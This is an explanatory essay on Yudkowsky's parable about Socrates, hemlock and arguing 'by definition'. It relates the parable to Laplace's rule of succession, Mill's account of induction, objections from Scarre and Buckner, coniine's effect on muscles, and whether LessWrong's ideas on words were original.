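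Yudkowsky could save his principle by stating it more carefully. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a statement as logically necessary if it follows from the laws of logic, and treats metaphysical necessity, the kind Kripke had in mind, as separate. "Water is H₂O" doesn't follow from the laws of logic, so if "all possible worlds" means all *logically* possible worlds, the statement is false in some of them and is no longer a counterexample. The standard metre remains a counterexample, because the laws of logic don't determine how long a bar is. To exclude it, Yudkowsky would have to restrict "true by definition" to cases where one expression is just short for another, as "bachelor" might be for "unmarried man". Kripke similarly restricted the word "analytic" to statements whose meaning makes them true in every possible world.

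The standard metre doesn't help the student, however. Someone who knows only that the bar is one metre long by definition can't tell whether it will fit through a door. They would have found the sentence true whatever the bar's length, so its likelihood ratio is 1 for any hypothesis about that length, even though the sentence is not true in all possible worlds. The argument about the syllogism does not depend on the broader principle. The syllogism is valid in every possible world, unlike the statement about the bar, and anyone can see that it is valid without doing an experiment, unlike the statement about water.

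## How can we predict that hemlock will kill him?

The onlooker can make a good prediction about Socrates from what happened to people like him. Yudkowsky gives an example in the text on Read the Sequences. Everything the onlooker has seen that wears clothing, speaks and uses tools has also breathed air and had red blood. The last thirty such beings the onlooker saw drink hemlock soon fell over and stopped moving. Socrates wears a toga, speaks fluent Greek and has just drunk hemlock, so he will probably fall over too.

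Induction, or inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, lets us predict that hemlock will kill Socrates without defining "man." It is never certain, but it works because people form an empirical cluster, a group of things that share many properties, so seeing some of the properties makes the others probable.

### How sure should thirty deaths make us?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula in the 18th century, the rule of succession, that puts a number on such predictions. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* cases, the probability that it will happen in the next one is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Thirty deaths in thirty cases give

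(30 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 31/32,

or about 97%.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose hemlock kills some unknown fraction *p* of drinkers like Socrates. Before seeing anybody drink it, the onlooker treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If *p* were one half, thirty deaths in a row would be a one-in-a-billion coincidence. If it were 0.99, they would happen about 74% of the time. The deaths therefore make high values of *p* far more probable than low ones. The probability that Socrates will die is the average of *p*, with each value weighted by *p*³⁰, the chance of thirty deaths in a row. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

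∫*p*³¹ d*p* ÷ ∫*p*³⁰ d*p* = 1/32 ÷ 1/31 = 31/32.

More deaths would bring the figure closer to 100% without ever reaching it. Three hundred out of three hundred would give 301/302, or 99.7%.

A uniform prior suits someone who knows only that people who drink hemlock may live or die. An onlooker who already knew it was a poison should be more confident that the drinker will die. Laplace recognized this limitation in his best-known example. By his rule, five thousand years of sunrises give odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

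The rule also relies on Socrates resembling the thirty earlier drinkers in whatever affects how hemlock works. His wisdom and goodness, which made the onlooker wonder, probably make no difference, but the amount of poison in the cup does. Someone has to study poisons to learn this, because it doesn't follow from the formula or from the meaning of "man".

### How a name hides the guess

The rule of succession also applies to the barrel of blue eggs and red cubes in *Words as Hidden Inferences*, also on Read the Sequences. After 11 blue eggs out of 11, the rule gives a probability of 12/13, or about 92%, that the next egg is blue. Yudkowsky's second guess would be red, the colour of the cubes, but the egg might instead have a picture of a horse on it.

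The names "blegg" for a blue egg and "rube" for a red cube hide this uncertainty, because calling the next egg a blegg feels like just recognising it. An onlooker who sees Socrates' face and toga and thinks "a man" is making a larger inference of the same kind, that Socrates has human biochemistry.

Quick inferences from appearance are usually useful. Someone who sees a large striped cat spring from the shadows and thinks "A tiger!" is better off than someone who stops to consider how often striped things have been dangerous. People go wrong when they explain their reasoning afterwards. Yudkowsky imagines asking an Aristotelian philosopher whether Carol the grocer is mortal. The philosopher says yes, because Carol is human and all humans are mortal, and claims this is certain because it is true by definition. But the philosopher's actual reason for expecting Carol to die is the same as everyone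 else's, that she looks like other people.

This is why Yudkowsky calls it a "common misconception" that you can define a word any way you like. He says this would be true if people never took more information out of a word than they put in. But giving several things one name can lead people to expect them to be alike, and giving similar things two names can stop people from expecting the similarity. A careless definition can therefore lead to bad guesses that its author never intended.

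A commenter under *Words as Hidden Inferences* disagreed, arguing that a definition may lead to errors if people ignore its consequences, but that this does not limit what anyone can define. Barry, a character in *Disputing Definitions*, also insists that he can define a word as he likes so long as he uses it consistently. They are right about the logic. Someone can stipulate that "blegg" means any egg-shaped object in the barrel, whatever its colour, and this does no harm as long as they infer only the shape from the name.

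Yudkowsky already concedes this with his "if". He doubts that people can stick to the definitions they stipulate, but that is a question for psychology, and the essay cites no experiments. The tiger example is weak evidence about words because, as another commenter pointed out, people probably react to a tiger before any word comes to mind. The student in the parable, though fictional, is a better illustration, because the student includes mortality in the definition of "man" and then calls Socrates a man on sight.

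### What if Socrates took an antidote?

In *Arguing "By Definition"*, a later essay in the series, Yudkowsky supposes that somebody has seen Socrates in the fields with herbalists, who seemed to be preparing an antidote. None of the earlier drinkers had taken one, so Socrates may be an exception.

Some invented numbers show how the onlooker should respond. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Socrates took an antidote, and a 50% chance that it works if he did. The chance that he is protected is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. If he isn't, he faces the same 97% risk as before, so

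P(Socrates dies) = 0.7 × 0.97 ≈ 0.68.

Even if the student argues that Socrates is human and humans are mortal by definition, 97% is the wrong estimate once the onlooker knows that Socrates has been out with the herbalists. It would be reasonable if the onlooker knew only that he was human and drank hemlock. Yudkowsky compares keeping the estimate at 97% to insisting that a fair coin has a 50% chance of showing heads after you have seen that it shows heads.

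Not every new fact about Socrates affects the prediction. If he turned out to have nine fingers, Yudkowsky would barely change his estimate, because losing a finger would not have altered the rest of Socrates's biochemistry. This would be true even if the dictionary said that humans have ten fingers.

Yudkowsky also suggests that people tend to add "by definition" when somebody has raised a doubt they would rather dismiss than discuss. If nobody doubts the prediction, it is enough to say that humans are vulnerable to hemlock. He says he has watched for the phrase for thirteen years, though he admits he kept no real statistics.

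### How hemlock kills

Once the bystanders see the herbalists, they can discuss what hemlock does to the body and whether anything can stop it, which is more useful than discussing whether Socrates is human. Yudkowsky says that coniine, a poison in the plant, paralyses the muscles until the victim suffocates.

*Acute Intoxication With Poison Hemlock (Conium maculatum)* (Nunes, Pina and colleagues, 2025) gives a largely similar account. Nerves make muscles contract by releasing a chemical, acetylcholine, that acts on receptors in the muscle. Coniine, which resembles nicotine, acts on the same receptors, first stimulating them and then blocking them. The muscles weaken, and in severe cases the victim stops breathing and the circulation collapses. *The killer of Socrates* (Hotti and Rischer, 2017) describes an 1898 experiment in which two researchers paralysed a frog with coniine and stimulated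 its nerves with electricity. They got no response, and traced the failure to the nerve endings inside the muscles.

Nunes and colleagues report that no antidote is available even now, so a 50% chance that the herbalists had found one was generous. If the onlooker lowers it to 5%, the risk to Socrates goes back up to about 94%. A ventilator can save people by keeping them breathing while the poison wears off. The two patients Nunes and colleagues describe, who had eaten hemlock from their garden in Portugal, both recovered fully without needing one, although one had seizures for an hour.

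The onlooker's prediction also depends heavily on choosing the right cases. Applying the rule of succession to these two patients alone, neither of whom died, would put the next person's risk of death at (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25%. That figure is useless for Socrates, who has drunk a dose meant to kill him and cannot get hospital treatment. *Conium Maculatum, one plant, four presentations*, a report on four other poisonings, found that symptoms varied greatly and that the outcome depended heavily on early treatment. All these people were human by any ordinary definition, so the definition can't explain why some of them fared better than others.

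The parable's timing also conflicts with the medical evidence. Yudkowsky's imagined reasoner predicts that Socrates will collapse within five minutes, and the student expects it "any minute now". According to Nunes and colleagues, symptoms usually begin 60 to 90 minutes after someone swallows the plant, and sometimes take up to four hours. A large dose in liquid form may act faster. But Socrates is almost as likely to be on his feet after five minutes if he is dying as if he isn't, so an onlooker learns very little from seeing him still standing.

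### What definitions are good for

Yudkowsky advises readers to drop the phrase "by definition" almost entirely outside mathematics. Some readers thought he was discarding something useful. Frank Hirsch, commenting on *Arguing "By Definition"*, argued that a debate without definitions is like a formula with an important variable left unspecified, because nobody can tell what the claim is. If a speaker quietly changes a word's meaning halfway through, listeners can hold the speaker to the original definition.

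Another reader searched their own sent emails for "by definition" and found a few bad uses, but also a good one. Some software teams use "velocity" to mean the total estimated size of the features they finished in the previous round of work. Newcomers sometimes ask how much they should lower the velocity when a colleague goes on holiday. The reader reminds them that velocity is by definition something a team observes, not something it decides.

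Yudkowsky replied to Hirsch that he thought definitions had uses, but wanted to separate problems of communication from problems of inference that one person could solve alone. A definition clears up the confusion about velocity, which is a problem of communication. An onlooker with nobody to talk to would still have to infer whether Socrates will die. Hirsch's method would also reveal that the student uses "man" in two senses.

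### Mill and the Duke of Wellington

Mill described this kind of inference in 1843, in a passage available on the Logic Museum site where he complains that the syllogism assumes its conclusion. He argues that if somebody doubts that Socrates is mortal, the same doubt applies to "All men are mortal", so the general statement cannot remove it.

Yet people do seem to learn things this way. The Duke of Wellington, who had defeated Napoleon at Waterloo, was still alive when Mill wrote, but everyone believed that he was mortal. If asked why, they would probably have said that all men are. Richard Whately, an archbishop who wrote on logic, held that reasoning only draws out what we have already admitted by implication. Mill thought this did not remove the difficulty, because if people had asserted the Duke's mortality without realising it, they should have checked it before asserting that all men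 are mortal.

Mill's solution is to separate making an inference from recording it. John, Thomas and everyone else who lived long ago have died, and from those deaths we infer that the Duke and other men will die too. We record all this in one short sentence, "All men are mortal". When we later apply the sentence to the Duke, we are only reading back a record of what we had already inferred. The past deaths are all the evidence there is, and the general statement adds "not one iota" to it.

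So we could go straight from the past deaths to the Duke, and Mill thinks people reason like this all the time. A child who has burnt a finger avoids the next candle without thinking of the general rule that fire burns. Mill also describes a Scottish manufacturer who hired an English dyer, famous for his fine colours, to teach the other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful and could not explain the proportions, having learned from many individual cases without forming a rule.

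Mill still found syllogisms useful as a test of reasoning, as Godden (2017) explains in *Mill on logic*. Writing an inference out as a syllogism makes people state the general premise they are relying on, which gives them a chance to notice if it is false. An onlooker who wrote down "everyone who drinks hemlock soon dies" might remember the old woman of Attica and realize that the premise is false.

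Yudkowsky predicts Socrates's death directly from what happened to the last thirty drinkers, as Mill recommends. But the two writers attack different versions of "All men are mortal". Mill treats it as a summary of cases, and objects that nobody can be sure of it while still doubting that Socrates is mortal. The student treats it as a definition, which puts the premise beyond doubt but leaves it uncertain whether Socrates is a man. Mill also had an answer to this version. Godden reports that Mill called a proposition "verbal" if its predicate only repeats part of what its subject means, and thought that only other propositions could give us new information about their subjects.

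The rule of succession shows that the direct route is better than Mill realised. He claimed that experience strong enough to justify a single prediction must also support a general rule. But under a uniform prior, thirty deaths in thirty cases make the probability that the next *m* drinkers will *all* die

31/(31 + *m*).

The probability that hemlock will kill the next drinker is 97%, but the probability that it will kill all of the next thousand is only 3%. The onlooker can be confident both that hemlock will kill Socrates and that somebody will eventually survive it. Mill allowed that inferring Socrates' death from the general statement might be the safest method, but on these assumptions it is much riskier than inferring it directly from past deaths.

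Godden repeats another objection, from Geoffrey Scarre, to Mill's claim that *every* syllogism assumes its conclusion. Scarre points out that we can learn from the statute that all British citizens over 18 may vote in parliamentary elections, without first checking whether a particular citizen, Jim, may vote. This is a good reply to Mill, but it doesn't help the student, because a definition of "man" can't make Socrates vulnerable to hemlock in the way that a statute can give Jim the vote.

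Edward Buckner, in a 2007 commentary on the Logic Museum page, calls Mill's reasoning "an astonishingly bad argument". Suppose an examiner has marked a set of anonymous papers and is certain that all the candidates passed. The examiner may not know that Susan was a candidate, and so may be unsure whether she passed. Someone can therefore be certain of a general statement and uncertain about a case that falls under it. If the examiner then learns that Susan sat the exam, the examiner can use a syllogism to discover that she passed.

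Buckner is right that Mill overstated his case. But the examiner is certain only because they marked every paper, including Susan's. The evidence that Susan passed is still her own paper, which supports Mill's view of where the evidence lies. Nobody can check all men in the same way, because some are still alive.

The objection does not affect the parable, because Yudkowsky and Buckner both place the doubt in the second premise. The examiner can also check that premise more easily than the student can, since a list of entrants would show whether Susan was a candidate, whatever her result. The student's definition of "man" is like a rule that people count as candidates only once they have passed.

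### Was any of this new?

Locke had denied that anyone could be certain that hemlock will poison all men, and Mill had argued that we predict deaths from earlier deaths. Yudkowsky's essay mentions neither. One of its first commenters complained that too many posts on the blog tried to "reinvent philosophical wheels" without regard for the existing literature.

Yudkowsky answered that he knew the point was not original and was only re-explaining it. He thought the essay showed some familiarity with the literature, since it distinguished validity from truth and mentioned impossible possible worlds. He had left out the phrase "problem of induction" because he was writing for a wide audience and did not want to signal academic membership at the expense of clarity. The commenter then admitted being too harsh and praised his writing, but still wanted a separate feed for posts about bias. Yudkowsky's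 defence is reasonable for a blog post, though naming Mill would have helped readers who wanted to know more.

Reason (2021), in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, tried to answer the same question for the whole of *A Human's Guide to Words*. In 2020 Reason had offered bounties to anyone who found clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky or the blogger Scott Alexander had presented as their own. Reason eventually gave up on a full answer, partly because a proper survey would have taken years. Another difficulty was that Yudkowsky openly credits many of his sources, including the American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce and William James, and whether he improved on them or merely repeated them seemed to Reason largely a matter of opinion.

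Some of the precedents are clear. In work published in 1953, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call by one name may share only overlapping similarities, with no single feature common to all. But Reason also found a case in which Yudkowsky came first. He proposed that people stuck in an argument should try to continue without the disputed word, several years before the philosopher David Chalmers published a nearly identical method in 2011.

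Reason also interviewed Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher who had read LessWrong as a graduate student. Livengood did not think its writers were doing anything wildly different from academic philosophers. He thought their discussions resembled those of bright graduate students who had good ideas but lacked the professional vocabulary. Reason concludes that recent academic philosophy broadly agrees with the series about how words work, but reached those views earlier.
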